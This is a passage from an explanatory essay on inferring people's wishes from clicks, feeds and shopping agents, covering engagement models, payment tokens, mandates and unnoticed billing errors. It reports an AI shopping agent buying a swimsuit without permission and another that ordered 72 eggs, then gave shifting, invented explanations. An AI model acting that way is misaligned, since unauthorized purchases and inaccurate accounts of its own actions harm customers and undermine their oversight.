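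*Feature-Enhanced Network with Hybrid Debiasing Strategies for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2023) gives more weight to clicks on lower search results. A click on the top result counts as 1, a click on the second as 1.19 and a click on the tenth as 2.51. The researchers first tried to learn the weights automatically, but the learned weights didn't follow the expected pattern down the page. They suspected that invalid clicks, deliberate attacks and other biases had contaminated the data, and based the weights on click rates at each position instead. This is only a rough solution, because better results tend to appear higher up and would get more clicks anyway.

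Even a perfect correction for position would leave the toy dinosaur in the customer's profile, because the correction accounts for what people had a chance to see but not why they chose an item.

### When more engagement makes people worse off

People also click on things they would rather not spend time on. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of crisps. A considerate host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

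Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item in a feed, the impulsive self may carry on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, the considered self decides whether to stay. The considered self also decides whether to visit the platform at all, taking into account that the impulsive self may keep them there too long. Four quantities determine what happens:

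- *Value* is how much the considered self gets from an item while still interested.
- *Cost* is what the person could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- *Span* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self is still interested.
- *Moreishness* is the chance that the impulsive self carries on regardless.

A visit has two phases. While the considered self is interested, the person views 1 ÷ (1 − span) items on average and gains the value minus the cost from each. After that, the impulsive self keeps them there for another moreishness ÷ (1 − moreishness) items on average, and each one costs them time without giving them anything. This gives two formulas:

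Items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − span) + moreishness ÷ (1 − moreishness)

Net benefit = (value − cost) ÷ (1 − span) − cost × moreishness ÷ (1 − moreishness)

The following invented feeds all have a value of 3 and a cost of 1 per item.

| Feed | Span | Moreishness | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
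| Even harder to stop | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |

Making the feed interesting for longer and making it harder to stop viewing both double the number of items viewed, but the first doubles the benefit to the user and the second halves it. A platform that measured only the length of visits couldn't tell these changes apart. If it kept making the feed harder to stop viewing, visits would grow to 15 items, and then the user would abruptly quit the platform because visiting would leave them worse off.

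Content that hooks people is sometimes also more enjoyable, so moreish content isn't always bad. Suppose the value of an item rises steadily from 3 towards 4 as moreishness goes from 0 to 1, while span stays at 0.8. The user then benefits most at a moreishness of about 0.55, when they view about six items. But a platform that aimed for the longest visits would raise moreishness to about 0.94, and the user would view nearly 20 items and gain nothing overall.

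Engagement can also be misleading when no content is moreish. Someone who wants to fix a tap may watch a long series of videos because the platform doesn't offer a short one that would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the engagement-maximising feed is close to the best one for the user if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. More clicks are then a reasonable sign that people are better off.

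The model assumes that the platform wants to make its users happy, so it shows how a well-meaning company could still harm them by misreading their behaviour. It also defines users' welfare as what their considered self wants, although someone who plans to watch only documentaries may be too strict about what is worth their time. Finally, it assumes that people correctly predict how much they will benefit from a visit. But someone may keep returning to a feed that makes them worse off, so the model may understate the harm.

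A platform could find out which kind of feed it has by surveying people after their visits and checking whether longer visits go with higher or lower satisfaction. It could also ask how long they had meant to stay. Surveys yield far less data than clicks, but they could show the platform when to rely less on clicks.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking matched what its users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and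 said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

People rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological feed.

The engagement ranking also chose tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the chronological feed. Yet users said they wanted the political tweets it chose less than those in the chronological feed.

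Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, using the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of about 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Attacks on that side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Giving people what they ask for could therefore make their feeds more one-sided, though the result might differ on a real platform, which could choose from far more than 20 tweets.

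The differences in ratings were small, and the study covered only one period on Twitter, which has since been renamed X and may now rank posts differently. Participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The results fit the idea that people have both impulsive and considered preferences, but the experiment didn't test Kleinberg's model directly.

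*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests why some kinds of engagement mislead more than others. The study compared what 715 US users of X valued, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts that people followed tended to match their values (correlation 0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts tended slightly the other way (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, and in a repeat of the study Republicans showed a slight match instead.

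Replies may be part of the reason. People's likes matched their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did, perhaps because people often reply to posts that annoy them. X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so an angry reply could bring someone more of what made them angry. Epstein and colleagues had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test.

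### Stated interests are incomplete too

The feeds people choose for themselves can differ greatly from what a platform would show them. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults built their own news feeds from a fixed pool of posts. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximising feed less than randomly generated feeds did.

A recent audit weakens the case for platforms asking people what they want and ignoring their clicks. In *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, Park (2026) compared the interests that users of a mobile news app had selected with the articles they opened between January and June 2026. For 77% of 698 users, the category they read most was among their stated interests.

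Many people select the same popular categories, so finding a user's most-read category on their list of interests is less impressive than it sounds. When Park shuffled the lists between users at random, the most-read category still appeared on the list 62% of the time. Stated interests are still informative, but a single match is a lenient test.

Park also compared each person's stated interests with the three categories they opened most. The score was the number of categories on both lists divided by the number on either list. For example, someone who selected politics, sport and business but mostly read politics, crime and weather would score 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. The average score was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the shuffled lists. The average was 0.30 among people who had opened at least five articles, so some of the mismatch came from having too few clicks to judge by.

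Park considers stated interests "informative but incomplete". They show people's broad interests but miss much of what those people read from day to day. Someone who never thought to select "weather" may still want to know about a storm.

The app's clicks are also an incomplete measure of what people wanted. A click shows that someone opened an article, not that they read it or found it worthwhile. About 65% of clicks came through headline sections, so the clicks partly reflect which articles the app displayed there. When a person's clicks differ from their stated interests, the audit can't show which is closer to what they want.

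How a platform asks users what they want also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants were interviewed about what they wanted from their feed, and others adjusted settings by hand. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the resulting feed to a baseline feed and 29% preferred the baseline. Among those who used the settings, the split was 33% to 28%, too close to show a real preference. A list of categories to tick, like the one in the news app, may therefore understate how much a platform could learn by asking.

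### Clicking to steer the feed

Many people now know that platforms learn from their clicks, and they choose what to click with that in mind. For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese social media platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Interviewees described opening posts to get more like them and quickly skipping posts to get fewer. Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback". The interviewees used it especially to make their feeds more relevant or varied.

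*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 750 people that tested this kind of steering. The researchers built a music player, which participants first used as they would an ordinary music service. Before a second session, the researchers gave each participant one of three descriptions of how the player learned their tastes. People told that it relied mainly on likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as people told that it relied mainly on listening time.

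To check whether these people were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted, Cen and colleagues told half the participants they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half only that the study was about music preferences. The two groups behaved differently on almost every measure, which suggests that people were trying to improve their own recommendations. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored songs or posts they liked so that the platform wouldn't show them too many more, and some kept separate accounts for different moods.

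Deliberate clicks can be better or worse evidence than ordinary ones, depending on whether the system interprets them as the person intended. Someone who clicks "like" on a song to get similar ones has more or less told the system what they want. But if they skip a song they enjoy because they don't want many more like it, the system may conclude that they dislike it. In the 2008 model, skipping the song almost at once would leave r close to zero, just as if they disliked it.

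Steering also makes old data less reliable when a platform changes its algorithm. Suppose a music service bases its recommendations on likes, and its users have learned to ration them. If the service then switches to using listening time, its records of past listening come from people who thought only their likes counted. Once they find out about the change, they may start skipping songs they would have played to the end.

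## How a shopping agent gets from a request to a payment

Unlike a recommender system, a shopping agent can turn a guess about what someone wants into an order. At a company event in June 2026, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, Jack Forestell, described a customer who tells ChatGPT they are looking for wireless headphones under $150. In his example, the chatbot then finds and buys a pair that fits the description (Ortutay and Sweet, *Visa thinks it’s a great idea for AI agents to shop*, 2026).

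This purchase takes about six steps. The customer's message and any later approval are observed actions. In between, the agent relies partly on facts, such as the price on a shop's page, and partly on guesses about what the customer wants.

| Step | Known | Guessed | Record left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the request | The customer's words | Whether they want suggestions or a purchase | The chat |
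| Filling in requirements | Past orders and settings, if the agent has access to them | The type of headphones, and whether $150 includes tax | Often none |
| Searching | What the shops' pages show | Costs and terms the pages leave out | The agent's own log |
| Choosing | Prices and specifications of the pairs it found | Which pair the customer would like best | The agent's explanation, if it gives one |
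| Filling the cart | Item, quantity and price | Whether the cart matches what the customer meant | The shop's copy of the cart |
| Paying | Shop, amount and card | Whether the customer agrees, if nobody asks them | A receipt and any record of approval |

### Suggestions or a purchase

Someone who is "looking for" headphones may want a list to choose from. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) arrange an agent's options as a ladder: it can recommend a product, shortlist it, put it in the cart, go to the checkout or complete the purchase. It can also look for more information, ask a question or stop. A customer who says "looking for" has asked only for a recommendation. Forestell's agent completes the purchase, which is reasonable only if the customer has separately given it permission to buy, such as through a setting.

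Finding a product that suits the customer doesn't give the agent permission to buy it. Shimizu and colleagues describe a shopper who dislikes stiff, narrow shoes and an agent that finds a discounted pair with a wide toe. The shopper would probably like them, but whether the agent should buy them without asking also depends on how well the product information addresses the shopper's concern, whether the shop accepts returns, how the price compares with what the shopper normally pays, and whether the purchase is urgent.

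A customer who wears glasses might like the look of a pair of headphones but worry that they will pinch. If no review mentions glasses and the shop doesn't accept returns, the agent could reasonably recommend the headphones, but it shouldn't buy them without being asked.

*ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, describes a woman who had returned a swimsuit and only wanted help finding a replacement. Her agent placed an order, paid for it with money from the refund and skipped the usual confirmation step. The article credits another Ukrainian site and doesn't name the agent. The original source is unclear, so the story illustrates the mistake but is weak evidence that it happened exactly this way.

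### Filling in what the customer left out

A request for "headphones" can mean earbuds or a pair that covers the ears. Past orders may show which phone the headphones have to work with, but probably not whether they are for the customer or, like the toy dinosaur, for a nephew. If the agent chooses earbuds, the order will list them without showing that the customer asked only for headphones.

Even the price limit is ambiguous. Suppose a pair costs $139.99 with free delivery, and sales tax is 8%. The total is $151.19, so the pair is within the limit if the customer meant the listed price but over it if they meant the total.

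The agent could ask the customer, or it could consider only pairs listed at $138.88 or less, which cost under $150 on either reading. The customer would miss a few slightly more expensive pairs but wouldn't have to answer a question. This works whenever some product satisfies every likely meaning of the request. It doesn't help with the choice between earbuds and larger headphones, because no pair is both.

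### What the agent can find out from shops

An agent can only compare shops whose sites it can access. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 555 business websites using two automated visitors that openly identified themselves as automated. Neither visitor could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%), and the share was 29% for retail sites. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon stops agents from buying on its platform and that United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. The "best" headphones an agent finds are therefore the best among the shops it can access, and the customer won't know which shops are missing unless the agent lists them.

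Shops that admit agents may not publish enough information for them to work out the full cost of a purchase. In a separate test of 330 online shops, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that an agent could do this from the published information at only 18. At the others, a real agent could often learn the total by going as far as the checkout, so it wouldn't necessarily overspend. But it would often have to choose a product before it could tell whether the total was within the customer's limit.

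Missing information makes it harder to accept an offer than to reject one, because an agent must confirm that an offer meets every condition before accepting it but can reject it for failing just one. In one example, an agent has to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget. The resort's page lists a nightly rate but doesn't include tax information, so the agent can't tell whether the stay is within budget. However, the page gives the exact cancellation rule, which is enough for the agent to reject the offer.

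If the agent had booked the room and the bill had exceeded the budget, the customer would have wanted to see the terms the page showed at the time, and the agent's own log would have been the only record of them. Shops change their pages, so an agent that saves a copy of the terms before buying gives the customer better evidence than one that saves only a link.

### Choosing a pair and filling the cart

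If ten pairs meet the stated conditions, the agent has to rank them, and the ranking may reflect more than the customer's taste. In *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT ranked products purely by relevance and gave no preference to those available through Instant Checkout, an earlier payment feature. But when several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT considered price, quality, availability and whether each shop offered Instant Checkout. OpenAI said this was to improve the user's experience. It also earned a fee on Instant Checkout sales, so a customer couldn't easily tell whether a shop came first because it was convenient for them or profitable for OpenAI.

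The cart turns these guesses into a definite list that the customer can check, but the customer may miss a mistake. In November 2026 an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs after giving an agent a photo of a shopping list. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the agent said it had put four cartons of 18 eggs "in the cart you checked out", which would mean that Smith approved the order himself.

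Smith asked for an explanation. The agent replied that it had no good answer and could find no note about why it chose four cartons. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, but Smith pointed out that the list had no such line. After that, the agent said it had added the eggs without any reason.

This is a single anecdote, based on a screenshot that Smith posted, but it shows why an agent's later explanation is a poor record of what it did. The agent had no record to consult, so its claim that it had misread a line was another guess, this one about its own behaviour. A better system would record the words that led to each item as the agent filled the cart. The milk would be linked to "milk" on the list and the eggs to nothing, which the software or Smith could have noticed before payment.

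### Card tokens and spending limits

To pay, the agent needs permission that the shop and the bank will accept. It could type in the customer's card number, but anyone who has that number can try to use it elsewhere. Payment companies instead issue a *token*, a number that stands in for the card. They can restrict what the token pays for and cancel it without replacing the card. The tokens for Instant Checkout, for example, worked only for specific amounts at specific shops.

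OpenAI's current system, ChatGPT Wallet, works in this order:

1. The customer adds a card once.
2. The agent prepares a purchase, and the customer reviews the items, the total and the card.
3. The customer approves it with a security check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan.
4. The system records what the customer allowed the agent to buy.
5. The payment network issues a token with its own card number, security code and expiry date.
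6. The agent uses the token to pay, so neither it nor the shop sees the real card details.

The token doesn't exist until the customer approves. This is a stronger safeguard than telling the agent to ask first, because an agent that forgot or misunderstood that instruction would still have no token. But it protects only payments that go through Wallet. If an agent is signed in to a shop that already holds the customer's card or store credit, something else has to stop it from spending that money. The swimsuit story is an example, since the agent reportedly used the refund.

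Visa's partnership with OpenAI, announced in June 2026, would also let an agent make purchases without asking for approval each time. According to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*, users could set spending caps, restrict which shops the agent may use and choose when it must ask for approval. If the payment network enforces the caps, they hold even when the agent misreads a request or a dishonest website tricks it.

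These limits reduce how much a wrong guess can cost, but they don't make the guess more accurate. A $150 cap would stop the agent from buying $400 headphones, but not from buying a $140 toaster from an approved shop or the wrong headphones for $149.

### Google's mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of shared rules for payments by agents, uses *mandates*, which are signed digital records of what a user authorised an agent to buy. An Intent Mandate records what the user asked for, and a Cart Mandate records the specific goods and price. In the version Google launched in 2025, when the user signs depends on whether they are present for the purchase.

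If the customer is present, the agent records the request for headphones under $150, finds a pair and adds it to a cart. The shop signs the cart to confirm that it will sell those goods at that price. The customer then reviews the cart and signs it too, and the payment goes ahead. If the agent chose the wrong type of headphones, the customer can see that before signing.

If the customer won't be present for the purchase, they sign the Intent Mandate in advance as a standing permission. It might allow the agent to buy one pair of wireless headphones for up to $150 within the next week. When the agent finds an offer that meets these conditions, it creates the Cart Mandate on the customer's behalf. The customer has then signed a description of the product without seeing the specific pair the agent chose.

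A third record, the Payment Mandate, shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. The protocol's specification also describes how to combine the mandates and receipts in a dispute. According to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the records can then show what information each participant received. These records exist only if the shop has adopted the protocol.

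### What a signature can and cannot prove

A digital signature uses a pair of matching keys. The customer's phone keeps one secret and uses it to calculate a code from the exact text of the mandate. Anyone with the other key, which is public, can check that the code fits the text. If someone changed "$150" to "$510" after the customer signed, the check would fail.

A valid signature is therefore good evidence that this text was signed with the customer's key and has not been altered since. The shop's signature is similar evidence of what the shop offered. Neither signature shows that the customer read the text carefully or that the agent understood the request.

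Suppose a customer wants headphones that block noise on a long flight. They ask for "wireless headphones under $150" and sign a mandate in those words. The agent buys $149 sports earbuds that let in outside sound so runners can hear traffic. The earbuds are wireless, they cost less than $150 and both signatures are valid. As de Valois-Franklin and colleagues point out, such protocols sign the transaction but not the decision that led to it.

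Forestell described a similar difficulty for Visa, in which the customer meant to buy something and the shop processed the order correctly, but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem". Visa says it is changing its tokens and the data it collects to prevent this. More data would help show where the mistake happened but wouldn't settle who should pay for it.

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, argues that mandates should also include the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept and conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and founder of Integria AI, imagines an agent that plans a family holiday within a $5,000 budget but books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The customer authorised every payment, and every company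 delivered what the agent ordered.

This would catch some of the mistakes. Software can check whether a flight is refundable or falls on the right weekend, if the airline states this clearly. It is much harder to check whether headphones are comfortable or a hotel is "near enough" to the beach, and the agent would still have to interpret these wishes if they were written into a mandate. A longer mandate also takes more effort to write, and a customer who has to list every preference before buying headphones may find it easier to choose a pair themselves.

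### What OpenAI's agents may do without asking

OpenAI has changed its approach to shopping several times in just over a year. The table shows how much each product or plan leaves to the agent.

| Product or plan | Date | What the agent can do alone | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout | September 2025 to March 2026 | Find and rank products | Taps "Buy" and confirms the order, delivery and payment details |
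| Visa partnership | Announced June 2026 | Eventually, buy within limits | Sets the limits and decides when the agent must ask |
| Dots | Launched September 2026 | Work continuously and take actions the user allows | Sets goals and rules |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Launched November 2026 | Find products and prepare a purchase | Approves every purchase with a security check |

Instant Checkout began with single items from US sellers on Etsy, an online marketplace. Ortutay and Sweet report that it was prone to errors and that few shops adopted it because OpenAI charged them 4% of each sale. OpenAI retired it in March 2026. The Visa partnership followed in June, before the two companies knew exactly what it would look like for users.

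Dots are OpenAI's personal agents, which keep working in the background. In *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), OpenAI says that each dot has its own computer and works across the apps its user connects. Users decide what a dot may do on its own and can set "Custom Rules", and OpenAI adds a separate check before a dot acts. A dot can therefore do many things without asking each time, but it can't pay through Wallet that way. OpenAI says in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) that Wallet "requires a security check for every purchase". Wallet was first available through dots, to US subscribers on the Pro plan.

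Wagman expects this requirement to disappear and thinks it should, because an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just "a faster checkout button". But before the customer approves anything, the agent has already done most of the work of buying headphones by interpreting the request, searching the shops and picking a pair. The approval takes a few seconds and is the customer's only chance to catch a mistake in those steps before the money leaves their account.

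OpenAI also expects approval of every purchase to be temporary, with users eventually handing purchases over to agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) also describes more control for the agents as the goal. Forestell said that most people would approve each purchase at first, but that after a thousand approvals the agent might ask, "Do you want me to just not check?"

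A thousand approvals would be useful evidence of how well an agent chooses, but only for similar purchases. If most were for groceries, they would be weak evidence of how well it chooses headphones, and any that the customer gave without looking would be no evidence at all. An agent that asked to buy without approval could limit the request to goods it had bought many times before, such as the household's usual milk. The customer would then stop checking only where the agent had a record of good guesses.

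### How much people say they would delegate

Wright, Oteh and colleagues (2026), in *Talk to my AI agent*, surveyed 25,590 people in 16 countries for the consulting firm Accenture in January 2026. Support fell sharply as the agent's freedom increased:

- 74% would let an agent carry out specific tasks strictly on instruction, such as returning shoes, renewing a subscription or reordering something.
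- 32% would let it choose what to buy within set limits, if they could check the choice before approving payment.
- 9% would let it choose and pay by itself within set limits.

The 74% of respondents were agreeing to tasks in which they had already decided what should happen, so the figure doesn't show that most people want an agent to choose their headphones. The headphones request belongs with the second group if the customer approves the purchase, as in Wallet, and with the third if the agent buys a pair without approval.

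Willingness to let an agent buy alone also varied with the type of purchase, from 12.5% for recurring services such as insurance and utilities to 7.0% for the lowest of the five types. In interviews, people were happier to hand over boring purchases than ones that mattered to them. One person from Hong Kong would let an agent buy detergent, rice and even plane tickets, but wanted to choose the hotel room and the airline seat.

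The survey also found that 74% would rather rely on a personal AI agent than on their best friend to buy something for them. This figure is separate from the other 74%, and it is compatible with the 9% because someone can trust an agent more than a friend and still not want either to spend money unsupervised.

Accenture, which advises companies on selling through AI agents, thinks full automation could spread faster than expected once protections are in place. It notes that 31% of people said trying an agent on cheap, low-risk purchases would make them more comfortable with letting it buy alone. That is plausible, but most respondents were predicting how they would use something they had never tried. The share of users who turn on standing permission, and who later turn it off, will be better evidence once Wallet or a similar service offers it.

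The research firm Gartner (2026) is more cautious about the demand. It advises companies to build tools that help people compare products and find deals, because shoppers want to make the final decision themselves. The need to check the AI's work may be another reason. In Gartner's survey of 846 US consumers in late 2025, 54% of those who had used AI while shopping for a recent purchase said they had to double-check its accuracy.

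## Why wrong inferences go unnoticed

An AI's wrong charges and purchases are easy for shoppers to miss, because they look like correct ones and few people read their bills closely. Shoppers can't correct or report mistakes they miss, so companies receive few complaints and may conclude that their systems are more accurate than they are.

### Genes that turn into dates

Microsoft Excel has misread gene names as dates often enough for researchers to count the errors. When someone typed "MARCH1", the name of a human gene, Excel interpreted this as 1 March and changed the cell to "1-Mar". It also changed "SEPT2" to "2-Sep". Excel gave no warning, and the new entries were valid dates.

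Scientists described the problem in 2004. *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta, 2016) reported how common it had become. The researchers wrote a program to search 35,175 Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals. It looked for columns with at least five gene names in the first 20 rows, then searched the rest of each column for dates and similar errors. The researchers opened every suspect file to confirm the errors. Of 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained errors.

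A follow-up, *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021), found errors in 3,436 of 11,117 papers published between 2014 and 2020, or 30.9%. That rate is about 50% higher than in the 2016 study, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the follow-up covered many more journals and its software also caught five-digit numbers, the form in which spreadsheets store dates internally. The share stayed between 28% and 33% every year, so the publicity around the 2016 study apparently made no difference.

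Some of the errors were in the first few lines of a file, though any geneticist would know that "1-Mar" isn't a gene. This suggested to Ziemann and colleagues that nobody had reviewed the file properly. Peer reviewers have little time to read thousands of rows of data, although they could sort the column to bring the dates to the top. Some scientists argue that these errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions, which may be another reason the errors survived.

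Some errors can't be fixed even after they are found. Of the 987 files with errors in the 2016 study, 166 contained nothing else that could identify the original gene. The paper on *Gene Updater*, a tool that repairs such files, gives the example of "Mar-01", which could originally have been either of two genes, MARCH1 or MARC1.

The committee that names human genes eventually changed MARCH1 to MARCHF1 so that spreadsheets would stop converting it to a date. Microsoft has since let users turn the conversion off, according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft fixes Excel feature that forced scientists to rename human genes* (2023).

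### When doing nothing means yes

Someone who overlooks a charge does nothing about it, and many billing systems treat doing nothing as agreement. Fin's assumed resolutions and automatically renewing subscriptions both work this way. A monthly payment may come from a happy subscriber or from someone who has forgotten the subscription.

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses card replacements to estimate how many subscribers would leave if their subscriptions ended unless they acted to keep them. When a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card, the subscriber usually has to give the service the new details, or the subscription ends. Across about 635,000 subscriptions to ten large US services, about 2% of the original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with about 8% a month around a card replacement.

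Einav and colleagues then modelled what would happen if subscribers thought about every renewal. They estimated that people make an active decision in only 18% of ordinary months, and that this inattention raises a service's revenue by 87% on average, with a range of 14% to 230% across services. At the service with the largest effect, subscriptions lasted an average of 14.2 months, but the researchers estimated they would last only 3.9 months if everyone paid attention.

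Inattention may not explain all of this. Some people may have wanted to leave earlier but found cancelling a nuisance, and a model based on that explanation fits the data almost as well. Others may have moved the subscription to a different card, which the economists couldn't see. But spending on petrol and groceries with the replacement cards recovered fully, so most people seem to have kept using them as before.

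Treating silence as a no would also cause mistakes. About 20% of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months eventually came back, and some of their owners may never have meant to leave.

### Charges that few people read

US phone companies have long let other firms add charges to their customers' bills. Some added charges customers had never agreed to, a fraud regulators call *cramming*. The FTC, a US consumer protection agency, sued one group of firms for collecting more than $37 million this way between 2004 and 2009. A survey of 1,087 of the firms' supposed customers found that nearly 97% had not agreed to buy anything and only 5% knew about the charge.

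At a later event on cramming, the FTC explained that people may pay the total without reading each line. The charges were also small and had vague names. *Cramming*, a fact sheet from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, gives a range of $1.99 to $19.99 a month and lists labels such as "service fee" and "membership".

Mobile phone customers also missed such charges. The Durango Herald reported on a survey in which the Vermont attorney general's office asked people to look at the charges from other companies on their mobile bills. Of the 802 who replied, 60% said the charges were unauthorised, and more than 55% hadn't known about any of them until the survey. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so these shares could be too high for customers in general.

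Crammers put unauthorized charges on people's phone bills and wanted the charges to go unnoticed. An honest shop has no such motive, and its customers probably catch more mistakes. But they may still miss an extra $3 carton of milk on a $90 grocery bill, especially if the total looks about right.

### Choice blindness

People may accept the wrong item even when they look straight at it. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed pairs of photographs of women's faces to 120 people and asked which face they found more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs each person saw, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it.

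Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Most people explained a choice they hadn't made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Johansson and colleagues named the effect *choice blindness*.

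In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) tried a similar trick on 180 customers at a Swedish supermarket. The customers tasted two jams, smelled two teas and picked a favourite from each pair. The jars had a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so an experimenter could turn one over and serve the other product from what looked like the same jar. Customers then tried what seemed to be their favourite again and explained why they preferred it.

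Customers noticed about 14% of the swaps immediately. The figure rises to about a third if it includes people who spoke up later or remarked that the product now seemed stronger or sweeter. Even when the experimenters swapped cinnamon-apple jam with bitter grapefruit, customers noticed no more than half the time. The half of participants who expected to take their chosen product home noticed fewer of the tea swaps than the others did, and about as many of the jam swaps.

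Other researchers have reproduced the basic result. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people in Singapore did the face task on a computer and noticed 16.9% of the swaps at the time. Their liking for the faces they thought they had chosen also increased slightly, but this effect didn't last for days or weeks.

But people who say nothing may still have noticed. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) describes two computer experiments with 64 people, one using colour photographs and the other using faces. Participants reported 56% of the photograph swaps and 60% of the face swaps at the time. Afterwards, the researchers asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet of all the pairs. They identified 115 of the 138 photograph swaps they hadn't reported, but only 20 of the 68 face swaps.

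Participants' pupils also widened when they saw swaps they didn't report, which suggests surprise. Some said they had assumed that they pressed the wrong key or that the computer made an error. In the photograph experiment, most of those who never objected thought the swaps were part of the study. These results come from computer tasks, so they don't show how many people noticed the card trick or the jars, but they suggest that some of those who kept quiet may have noticed.

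A company receives no complaint from customers who never notice they got the wrong headphones, or from those who notice but blame themselves. Customers in the second group might use an easy "this isn't what I wanted" button, but the company would need a different remedy for the first.

People are probably more likely to notice a wrong inference when it involves familiar goods. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children noticed about 85% of swaps between chocolate brands they knew. A household would likely spot the wrong brand of its usual milk, but a first-time buyer of headphones has less to compare them with. If an agent chose the headphones, the buyer may not even have had a particular pair in mind.

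### Thirty complaints for 200 errors

Suppose a shop issues 10,000 receipts and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. Customers notice 30% of the errors, or 60, and report half of those, so the shop receives 30 complaints. A manager who estimated the error rate from complaints would put it at 0.3%, when the true rate is nearly seven times as high.

The number of complaints is the number of receipts multiplied by the error rate, the share of errors that customers notice and the share of those that they report. A change in complaints could therefore come from any of the last three:

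| Situation | Errors | Noticed | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original shop | 200 | 60 | 30 |
| Software makes half as many errors | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| Receipts arrive late, so customers notice only 15% of errors | 200 | 30 | 15 |
| A new button makes complaining easier, so customers report 80% of the errors they notice | 200 | 60 | 48 |

Better software and late receipts each halve the number of complaints. The new button raises complaints by 60% without causing more errors, so a manager paid to keep complaints down has a reason not to add it. In its comments on phone billing, the FTC likewise warned that complaints "undoubtedly" and substantially understated the extent of cramming (unauthorized charges).

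Complaints can also mislead the shop about which errors occur. A customer who pays for milk they didn't take may ask for the money back, but one who gets free milk has little reason to mention it. If the 200 errors were split evenly between overcharges and undercharges, nearly all the complaints would probably be about overcharges. The shop might then set its software to require stronger evidence before charging, and see complaints fall while it gave away more milk.

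### Training on the other 170

After the shop corrects the 30 reported errors, its records still contain 170 wrong receipts. If it trains new software on every receipt that drew no complaint, treating each as correct, 1.7% of the examples will be wrong. These errors can do more harm than random ones, because software tends to make mistakes in the same kinds of situation. If the errors were scattered at random, correct examples of the same situations would greatly outnumber them.

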